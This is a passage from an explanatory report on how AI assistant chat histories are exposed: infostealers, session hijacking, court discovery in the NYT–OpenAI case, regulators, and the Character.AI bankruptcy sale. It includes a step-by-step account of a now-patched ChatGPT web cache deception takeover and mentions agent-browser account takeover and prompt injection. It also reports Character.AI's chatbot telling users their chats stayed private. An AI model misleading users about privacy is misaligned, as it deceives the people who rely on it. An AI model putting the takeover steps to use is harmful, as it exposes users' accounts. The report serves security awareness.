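A user also can't consent for everyone whose details appear in a chat. The patients in the clinical trial data and the children on the phone lists didn't press a share button, and they probably didn't know that someone had given their details to an assistant.

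## Stolen accounts and what a chat history is worth

A thief who gets into an account can take every chat and memory in it, even if the owner has never shared one. Thieves mostly get in with stolen passwords and session tokens. Researchers have also found flaws in ChatGPT's login system that could have let thieves in.

### How thieves get in

Infostealers usually come with something the user chose to install. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one Claude user who lost control of an account in August 2026 traced the infection to a pirated game. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a campaign that spread a Mac infostealer through ChatGPT share links. These links open the real ChatGPT site, which probably made the instructions in the shared chats look trustworthy.

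The malware's operator sells the data from each computer as a "log", a folder of everything the malware copied. Assistant logins are a small part of this data. SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) counts 642 million passwords from 13.2 million infections in 2025. SpyCloud, which collects stolen data to warn its customers, also recovered 6.2 million logins and login cookies for AI tools that year, about 1% of the number of passwords.

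A thief with a stolen session token needs neither the password nor any code sent to the owner's phone. Okta, which sells login software, says thieves load stolen tokens into "anti-detect" browsers built to get past security checks. They also route their traffic through other people's internet connections, so that a login from another country doesn't raise an alarm. Changing the password doesn't always end the stolen session.

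Thieves can also try passwords that leaked from other websites. SpyCloud reports that seven in ten consumers have reused an exposed password. Some passwords are easy to guess. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn’t Breached* (2025) found more than 2,800 stolen accounts whose passwords contained "chatgpt", and "Chatgpt999" alone appeared with ten different email addresses. Phishing can also get past a second login step, because some phishing kits pass everything the victim types, including the one-time code, to the real website and keep the resulting logged-in session.

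### The made-up stylesheet

In 2023, Gal Nagli, founder of the security company Shockwave, found a way to take over a ChatGPT account if its owner opened one link. The attack, called web cache deception, relied on the cache between ChatGPT's users and its main servers. Such a cache stores copies of files that are the same for everybody, such as the stylesheets (".css" files) that set a page's fonts and colours, and sends them to anyone who requests them, because they contain nothing private.

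When a user logged in, ChatGPT's website requested a session page that returned the user's name, email address, picture and access token, which works like a session token, according to Nagli's account in Security Affairs. The server returned the same data if someone added an invented file name to the end of the page's address, DarkRelay explains. An attacker could exploit this in six steps.

1. The attacker sends the victim a link to the session page with "victim.css" added to the address.
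2. The victim, who is already logged in to ChatGPT, opens the link, and the browser automatically attaches the login.
3. ChatGPT's server ignores the invented name and returns the victim's session data, including the token.
4. The cache follows its rule for addresses ending in ".css" and stores the reply as if it were a stylesheet.
5. The attacker opens the same address, and the cache sends the stored copy without checking who asked for it.
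6. The attacker uses the token to enter the account and read the chat history.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw by configuring the cache not to store that page. Unlike the Redis bug of the same year, Nagli's method would have let an attacker pick a victim and take over the whole account.

*ChatGPT Account Takeover*, by Sublimetechie, describes a related flaw that a researcher at Harel Security Research found in 2024. The cache stored any page whose address began with the path for share links, which seems harmless because shared chats are public. The researcher wrote an address that began with that path and continued with an encoded instruction to move to a different part of the site. The cache did not decode the instruction, so it treated the page as a shared chat, but OpenAI's server decoded it and returned the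 session data. The flaw put people at risk even if they had never shared a chat.

### Counting stolen logins

Group-IB (2023), a security company in Singapore, searched the logs on sale in criminal markets between June 2022 and May 2023 and found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of these logins must date from December 2022 or later.

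Group-IB later reported more than 225,000 logs containing ChatGPT logins between January and October 2023. This period overlaps the earlier one by five months, so the two figures can't be added together. The Hacker News (2024) breaks down the later figure, reporting more than 130,000 infected devices from June to October, 36% more than in the first five months of the year. That implies about 96,000 devices from January to May and about 226,000 in total, so the later figure also seems to count devices.

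Other companies have since counted different things. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) covers ChatGPT logins on sale, while KELA and SpyCloud counted what they had collected themselves. In September 2026, the security company SOCRadar analysed infostealer records linked to AI services, according to SecurityLab's *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (2026). Okta examined a single batch of logs that a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers.

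| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB | June 2022 to May 2023 | Infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins | 101,134 |
| The Hacker News, from Group-IB | January to October 2023 | Logs on sale with ChatGPT logins | over 225,000 |
| KELA | 2024 | Stolen accounts of OpenAI users | over 3 million |
| IBM | 2025 | ChatGPT logins on sale | over 300,000 |
| SpyCloud | 2025 | Logins and login cookies for all AI tools | 6.2 million |
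| Okta | One batch, August 2026 | Anthropic session tokens on 5,871 infected machines | 561, on 404 machines |
| SecurityLab, from SOCRadar | September 2026 | Infostealer records connected with AI services | over 1 million |

These figures don't form a trend. An IBM manager told Hurley (2026), in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, that the number of exposed ChatGPT logins in 2025 was about the same as the year before. IBM's 2024 count would therefore also have been around 300,000, a tenth of what KELA collected that year. Since the two companies were counting much the same thing, a gap that wide must come mostly from where each one looks and how it removes duplicates.

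### Why a saved login is not a break-in

A stolen login shows that malware copied data from a computer, but the thief may never have used the login, and it may no longer work. IBM found that none of the 300,000 ChatGPT logins on sale in 2025 was still valid. They came from infections and leaks in 2024 and earlier.

Fresh session tokens are more dangerous. In the batch Okta studied, 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens (29%) had not expired on the day the seller released them. Some of those would still have failed, for instance if the owner had logged out or an employer allowed access only from its own network.

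There are also more records than people. SOCRadar examined 482 large companies and found 5,434 records from only about 1,500 work email addresses. Its headline figure of more than 80,000 company domains counts companies whose addresses appeared in the logs, and SecurityLab warns against reading it as 80,000 break-ins.

The counts can also be too low. People who sign in to an assistant with a Google, Apple or Microsoft account have no separate password for it, so IBM could not identify them in the stolen data. Okta found Google session tokens on 4,144 of the 5,871 machines, and 94% of the tokens had not expired. These tokens may give access to Gemini as well as Gmail, but the logs don't show how many of these people used Gemini.

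The best evidence of actual intrusions comes from a provider's own monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users that a criminal had used stolen sessions to get into their accounts and use up their paid allowance. It signed those users out, removed their saved cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Several common infostealers had infected the users' computers, mostly on Windows, and Anthropic had no reason to think Claude was involved in the infections.

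Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reproduces a part of Anthropic's email that describes lost usage but does not mention chats. The thief could have used the same session to open the chat history, but reading old conversations doesn't visibly reduce a user's allowance the way new usage does.

### The 20 million accounts

On 6 February 2025, someone calling himself emirking claimed on a criminal forum to have access codes for more than 20 million OpenAI accounts. OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems.

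KELA checked the 30 logins that emirking had published as a sample and found that all of them were already in its collection of infostealer data. They came from 14 sources and several kinds of malware, and the infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. A theft from OpenAI's servers would not have left traces of each victim's infected computer.

The sample doesn't show where the rest of the accounts came from, or whether there were 20 million at all. Even if emirking had drawn the 30 at random and all of them matched, up to about 10% of the collection could still have had another origin, at the 95% confidence level. But a seller's sample is not random, and someone with data taken directly from OpenAI would have had good reason to include some of it. The forum post later disappeared.

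Sellers often repackage old logs as new leaks. SpyCloud compared a sample of these leaked lists with infostealer logs it already held and found that 51% of the records overlapped. For one widely reported list, the overlap was 60% to 80%, and some of its logins seemed to be invented.

A new password may be enough to secure an account after a breach at a provider. But if an infostealer took the password, the malware may still be on the computer and copy the new one too, which is why Anthropic told its users to remove the malware before doing anything else.

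### Theft without a login

Some thieves take chats from the user's own computer without opening the account. A browser extension that can read a page can usually read whatever the user sees there. In December 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users, was copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Deleting a chat afterwards or choosing a short retention period does not help against an extension that copies each message as it appears.

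Other extensions steal the login. CyberHoot's *Sneaky Browser Extensions Are Hijacking ChatGPT Sessions* (2026) describes extensions that, when a user opened ChatGPT, captured the session token and sent it to the attackers' servers. Some had been available in official extension stores.

Agents that run on the user's computer are another target because they keep settings, logins and notes in ordinary files. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock described an infostealer that had copied the configuration and memory files of OpenClaw, one of the agents that Dash, Ge and colleagues tested. The malware seems to have found them through a general search for interesting files, not a feature made for OpenClaw.

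Two newer infostealers look for data from AI tools. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reports that WardenStealer takes access tokens for Claude Code, login data for OpenAI's Codex and the settings of Claude's desktop app. SpyCloud has recorded more than 130,000 WardenStealer infections since August 2026. Aoki, which appeared in October, puts what it finds for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and other tools in a folder named AISessions.

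That is a change from February, when IBM's manager told Hurley that he saw no sign of criminals singling out AI desktop applications, and another analyst thought they eventually would. A folder for AI sessions shows that the malware's author expects buyers to want them, but it doesn't show whether buyers want the chats or the paid service.

### What thieves have done with the accounts

Most documented abuse of stolen accounts is financial. Malwarebytes explains that a Claude subscriber can pay for extra usage beyond the monthly plan and have the balance refill automatically, so a thief can keep buying more at the owner's expense. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves who used victims' saved cards to send gift subscriptions and left the password and email address unchanged so that the owner would not notice.

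Publicly known cases of criminals using the content of chats are much rarer. Probably the clearest involved a stolen database rather than stolen accounts. In 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.AI, a site where people talk to AI companions, often about sex, and took about 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts. Criminals reportedly contacted IT workers who appeared in the data and demanded access to their employers' systems. The email addresses made the threat possible because many of them revealed who had written the prompts.

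Sophos also saw criminals claim on underground forums that they might take AI prompts and generated data as collateral during attacks. These claims are weak evidence of what criminals do, but they suggest that some see value in the text itself.

The small number of published cases may understate how often stolen chat histories are misused. Victims of blackmail over private chats have strong reasons to keep quiet, and a fraudster who learned a victim's bank and recent worries from a chat history would have no reason to reveal it.

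### A simple model of what an intruder can reach

The amount of sensitive material in an account depends on how often its owner discloses something sensitive and on how far back the chats go. If *d* is the number of sensitive items per week, *A* the age of the account and *T* the retention period, both in weeks, then

items within reach ≈ *d* × min(*A*, *T*)

The formula uses the shorter of the two periods because a new account has little history even if the provider never deletes anything. Suppose someone types two sensitive things a week. With 30 days of retention, or about 4.3 weeks, an intruder finds about 9 items. With three years of history, or 156 weeks, the intruder finds about 312. The chance of a break-in is the same in both cases, but the loss is about 35 times as large with the longer history.

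Two items a week is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. Over a whole chat history, the paid donors averaged about six sensitive conversations by Zaman and Hoque's strict rating and roughly 400 sensitive messages by Zaman and Garimella's broad definition.

An intruder who isn't noticed also collects new chats as the owner writes them, which adds *d* × *w* items over *w* weeks. Thirteen weeks of access would add 26, for a total of about 35 with short retention and 338 with three years of history. Short retention therefore protects best against a quick theft and less against someone who, as IBM's manager told Hurley, can "sit, and watch, and discover what you're trying to develop".

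A connector to a much older store of data can expose more than the chats do, and a short chat retention period can't compensate for that. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the same person links a mailbox holding ten years of email with one sensitive message a week, or about 520 in all. Without the mailbox, cutting chat retention from three years to 30 days removes 97% of what an intruder can reach. With it, the same cut reduces the total from 832 to 529, only 36%.

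Intrusions have spread from one company to another through such permissions. According to Sophos, an employee of the web hosting company Vercel had signed up for Context.ai, an AI productivity tool, with a work Google account and granted it every permission it requested. Thieves broke into Context.ai, reportedly after an infostealer infected the device of someone who worked there, and used the stored permissions to reach Vercel's internal systems. Vercel disclosed the breach in April 2026.

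An assistant that operates a browser can give an attacker access to the user's other accounts. Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* shows how an attacker could obtain the login code that Slack, a workplace messaging service, emails to a user, then log in as that user from any browser. SOCRadar describes a similar risk for programmers, whose coding agents may be connected to their code, cloud servers and the systems that publish their software.

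An assistant's memory saves an intruder from reading three years of chats, which matters most to someone with thousands of stolen accounts. That advantage is shrinking because criminals can have a model read the chats for them. In one ransomware case that Sophos investigated, the attackers pressed the victim for payment by sending what seemed to be an AI-written analysis of the personal data and legal risks in the stolen files.

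Saved memories can also outlast the chats, so *T* does not limit them. The two studies of donated ChatGPT data found averages of 9 and 32 saved memories per person among those who had any. Most were harmless, but someone who keeps only 30 days of chats could have more saved memories than sensitive items in those chats.

### What buyers seem to want

The model measures what an intruder could read, but criminal markets suggest that most buyers of stolen accounts want cheap use of a paid assistant.

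Sellers mostly advertise the subscription. The security company eSentire found one renting out "shared" ChatGPT Plus accounts from $6.99 a month, which the renter uses alongside the original owner. The owner might see the renter's prompts, so this would be a poor way to spy on someone. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports earlier eSentire findings that criminals sold more than 400 generative AI logins a day, at $15 each.

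In *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙 cites Google researchers who found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. That offer makes sense to buyers who want computing credit, since any working account will do, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a particular person's conversations.

Some sellers have no stolen chats to offer. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes Poison Claude, a service with nearly 900 active users that collected free trial credits from fake accounts and sold access to Claude through them. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. These accounts have no real owner and no private history, yet buyers still want them. The discounts Kirk gives for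 the wider market, sometimes 70% to 90%, cover both fake and stolen accounts, so they don't show whether buyers pay extra for a victim's chats.

Buyers also can't tell from a seller's description how valuable an account's chats are. Buyers of infostealer logs can see which websites a log covers and where the infected computer was, according to Group-IB, so they can look for a certain bank or employer. They can't search for someone with an embarrassing secret, so a seller can't easily charge more for that person's account. Suppose that one account in 1,000 contains a chat that a blackmailer could turn into $5,000. Since nobody knows which account it is, the chance of getting it adds at most $5 to the price of each account, minus the cost of searching for the chat. A rival company or a former partner who already has a target might pay far more, but they may never buy from a public market, so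 its prices would not reflect their interest.

Email is probably worth more than chat history to most thieves, since a mailbox can be used to reset other passwords. A thief who buys a log often gets access to the mailbox too. In Okta's batch, machines with Google tokens outnumbered machines with Anthropic tokens by ten to one. To a thief who has both, the chat history is worth only what it adds to the email, such as a worry the owner described to an assistant but never put in a message to anyone.

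Fixed Intel reports that researchers at the security company Flare found AI subscriptions on sale beside email accounts and developer tools, but that doesn't show which of them is worth most. Low prices may also reflect supply more than the harm the data could do to its owner. Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 infostealer logs on sale in one market in the first half of 2025, and DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* (2026) says that prices for the cheapest kinds of stolen data have fallen to almost nothing.

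## Court orders, regulators and bankruptcies

A court can order an AI provider to hand over users' chats or to stop deleting them. If the provider goes bankrupt, a bankruptcy court can approve the sale of the chats along with the rest of the company.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The case is now one of 16 copyright lawsuits against OpenAI that a New York court handles together, according to the National Law Review (2026). During discovery, a pretrial stage in US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers, to look for text copied from their articles.

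On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), quotes the order and challenges it. Under the order, a deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI kept its own copy.

The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and developers who used OpenAI's API. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention, according to FAUN.dev's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*. Zero data retention protects user data from a preservation order because the provider has nothing to preserve.

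Wang granted the order within a day of the publishers' request, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs*. She thought people who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall would probably delete those chats, leaving the publishers unable to prove what had happened. OpenAI replied that the court had no evidence for this and was overriding the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users.

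The central question in the dispute was whether people delete infringing chats more often than other chats. If they don't, the remaining chats are a fair sample and the deleted ones add little evidence. OpenAI already kept deleted chats for up to 30 days, so the parties could have tested this on a small sample before the court required the company to keep everything.

OpenAI held the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025). Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but that the Times still wanted it to keep certain data from April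 to September 2025. A US user who deleted a chat that July therefore can't assume it was gone by the autumn.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats and first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) gives the original request as 120 million, perhaps because it counts from a later stage of the negotiations. OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that removing identifying details would take about 12 weeks.

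OpenAI drew the 20 million chats at random from consumer conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). All were at least five months old when Wang issued the preservation order, so most of the people affected had probably never deleted them.

OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. Wang rejected the proposal on 7 November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. The publishers reasonably argued that a search for their names would miss copied text that ChatGPT did not attribute, and that measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the chats in which it doesn't.

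Wang refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when it was removing identifying details from the chats and a protective order restricted how the publishers could use them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)).

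OpenAI complied. Its controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case. Zaman and Garimella's experiment with donated chats showed that removing names does not make a long personal conversation anonymous, but lawyers working under a protective order have little reason to identify strangers. The greater risk is probably a leak, since another copy of the chats now exists.

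OpenAI presents itself as defending its users, but Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a little unfair, since most people want to be able to return to their old chats. But OpenAI could produce chats from 2022 only because it keeps them indefinitely unless the user deletes them.

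In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). One log may be a single answer, so the 88 million logs can't safely be added to the 20 million conversations. The publishers have since asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. Users had complained in the same case that OpenAI deleted too little. As of November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

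### Police requests

OpenAI's published policy requires US police to have a search warrant, or something equivalent, before the company gives them the content of chats. A subpoena, which is easier to get, can be enough for basic account details.

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. An undercover agent had been talking online to someone suspected of running child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some harmless prompts. Investigators asked OpenAI who had typed those prompts, whereas police usually start with a suspect and ask for their messages. A provider can answer such a request only if it keeps prompts in a form it can search.

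Government requests for OpenAI user data were rare in the second half of 2024. Governments sent 71 requests and received data from 132 accounts, according to company figures reported by Forbes. A single civil lawsuit later involved 20 million conversations. These request figures are two years old and exclude chats that officers found on seized phones or laptops.

### Chats about a legal case

Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud in New York, used Claude to work out his defence and later sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents on devices it seized from his home. His lawyers argued that they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and by the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation.

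In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product rule protected Heppner's chats with Claude. The chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality, as Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his chats and disclose them to the authorities. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work-product rule did not apply because he had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

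On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled differently in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Her former employer wanted the chats, but the judge refused. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so using it did not amount to showing her work to an opponent.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the rule in civil cases protects material that a party prepares for litigation, and someone without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work. Rakoff's point about the privacy policy is easier to challenge, because email companies also reserve the right to answer legal demands, yet people don't usually lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Neither ruling binds other courts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a new "AI privilege", but for now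 people should assume that a court may read what they tell an assistant about a legal problem.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after the fault that showed people other users' chat titles. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and lacked a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer notices and a way to object to training.

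In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users and had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 breach. European law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that may put people at risk. OpenAI had published a blog post explaining the breach within days, but this did not count as notifying the regulator. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

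A Rome court suspended the Garante's fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The findings still describe one regulator's objections in detail, but they are no longer a reliable guide to what the law requires.

No regulator seems to have penalised a provider over the share links that appeared in search engines. European law requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Until a regulator or court decides, it is arguable whether the share links broke this rule. A provider would say that pressing the share button is an intervention, while a critic could reply that the user pressed it to show the chat to a friend and that the provider's default let search engines list it.

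### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Families had sued over suicides and self-harm that they blamed on its chatbots. Under Chapter 11, a firm can keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. The court's notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes a sale "free and clear" of other people's claims on those assets.

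Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general sent the court a list of the data at stake. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the list covered device identifiers, payment details, and the text of conversations and audio calls, including anything users had said about their mental health. The states cited company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18.

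By May 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, had recorded a clause in Character.AI's privacy policy that allowed the company to disclose "certain information" in connection with a merger or a "sale of company assets". Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July while looking for a buyer. The clause shows that the company had reserved some right to transfer data before the update, but not what it had told people who joined in earlier years.

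When asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot itself said it would not share them "without your explicit permission", according to the Trustee's filing. Few people read privacy policies, and many would believe the character they were talking to.

Bankruptcy law provides for an independent expert, the consumer privacy ombudsman, to tell the court how a sale of personal data would affect people's privacy. The judge must consider the ombudsman's report, but the ombudsman cannot veto the sale, the law firm Spencer Fane explains in *The New Distressed Asset*. The law requires an ombudsman only when the sale would breach the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. The safeguard therefore does least for customers whose provider reserved the right to sell their data or changed its policy before filing.

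Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) attributes the order to pressure from the states. In November the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

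Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, without users' data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the rest, including the chats, at $10 million in cash. That company was formed the day before Character.AI selected it and has not disclosed its owners, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and reports that the deal covers 21 million accounts. The whole bid comes to about $1.50 per account, but the price also includes the brand, the apps and the AI models.

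Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The distinction is fair, since people who want to keep using the app need the new owner to have their chats. It is less comforting to someone who stopped using the app in 2024, whose chats will also move unless they delete their account first.

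The company also promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects only the children it has identified, and the states had already warned that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably recorded many children as adults.

Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. An older case suggests that this is an overstatement. When the dating site True.com went bankrupt, its rival PlentyOfFish agreed to buy its members' data, then withdrew after the Texas attorney general objected that the transfer would break True.com's privacy policy, according to Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data*. But Character.AI's policy, unlike True.com's, did not clearly limit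 such transfers.

The states set nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks and a ban on training models on chats in ways users had not agreed to. They also asked that everyone get a chance to delete their data before the sale. None of the nine conditions appeared in the company's draft contract, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The judge can still impose terms or refuse the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

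Users can delete their accounts in the meantime, but the company's lawsuits may require it to keep copies, as happened at OpenAI. Deleting an account also doesn't change the AI models. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company trained its models on users' conversations and that models can retain personal details from their training data. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale. They cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including a 2022 case that involved children's information.

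## Designs for retention, sharing and memory

How much user data a thief, a court or the buyer of a bankrupt company can get depends on what the provider still stores. That depends largely on the default settings, because few users change the less visible ones. The table gives the defaults for personal accounts in late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long saved chats last | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months |
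| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Copies that reviewers handled last up to three years |
| If the user allows training | OpenAI may train on chats and memories | Anthropic may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years | Google may train on chats and have people review some of them |
| How long temporary chats last | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Who can open a shared chat | Anyone with the link | People invited by email, unless the user makes a public link | Anyone with the link |
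| What a shared chat shows | A snapshot, which can include images and files | A snapshot without the attached files | One answer or the whole chat, which readers can continue |
| When sharing ends | When the user deletes the link | When the user turns it off (unopened invitations lapse after 30 days) | After about six months, or when the user deletes the link |
| Memory | On | On, except for sensitive topics | On at its 2025 launch |
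| Login | Several methods, with a passkey as an option | Google account or emailed link | Google account |

Most entries come from the companies' help pages. The six-month expiry of Gemini links comes from Nerds Chalk's how-to article *How to Share Chat Responses on Google Gemini*, and ChatGPT's default memory setting comes from Popular Science.

The same companies set stricter rules for organisations. Gemini users at work cannot make public links until an administrator allows it, according to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot make public links at all, and Anthropic leaves memory off until the owner of the organisation's account turns it on. OpenAI does not train on business content by default. So several of the stricter designs discussed below are already in use, but the companies have chosen looser ones for individuals.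 The looser defaults partly serve the companies' own interests, but they also help people who never open the settings and would not otherwise discover a useful feature. In an organisation, an administrator can switch it on for everyone.

### How long to keep a chat

Five designs limit what a provider holds or can read. Ordinary users can get only the first two, and automatic expiry only on Gemini.

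| Design | What it protects against | What gets past it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Thieves, intruders and courts reaching old chats | Theft of recent chats, copies held elsewhere | Incidents and arithmetic |
| Temporary chats | Anyone who gets into the account later | The provider's copy while it lasts, copying as the user types | Reasoning |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Later break-ins and legal demands | Copying as requests arrive, other companies that handle them | Tests and incidents |
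| Storage under the user's own key | Stolen databases, demands on the provider | An infected device, text the model is reading | Reasoning |
| Confidential computing | Intruders and employees on the provider's machines | Stolen accounts, share links, prompt injection | Reasoning, with incidents that show its limits |

Google sets an 18-month limit on Gemini history by default, and users can change it to three months, 36 months or no limit. If someone typed two sensitive things a week for three years, an intruder could find about 312 of them with no limit, 156 under the default and 26 under the three-month setting. The copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached chats from 2022, is the best evidence that these limits matter. But expiry protects only the chats that a provider erased before a court ordered it to stop deleting data.

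It also doesn't apply to the copies that Google's reviewers have read. Another drawback is that people go back to old chats. A provider could reduce this problem by letting users mark the chats they want to keep.

Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether it could train on their chats. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Requiring a choice avoids relying on a default that users may not notice. However, agreeing to training also allows Anthropic to keep de-identified copies of chats for up to five years, so users cannot allow training without also allowing this retention.

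Google ties training to chat history. Turning off its "Keep activity" setting excludes future chats from both training and the user's history, and disconnects Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace. Gemini users seem to have no way to keep their history without contributing to training, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer separate settings. If more people refused, the companies would lose training data. The people most likely to refuse are probably those who discuss illness or legal trouble, so the models might improve least on the subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

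Temporary chats stay out of the sidebar and the memory, but the provider keeps a copy for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google manages with 72 hours, partly to cover a system failure, which suggests that routine abuse checks may not need a month. (A chat that a safety reviewer has read can stay longer.)

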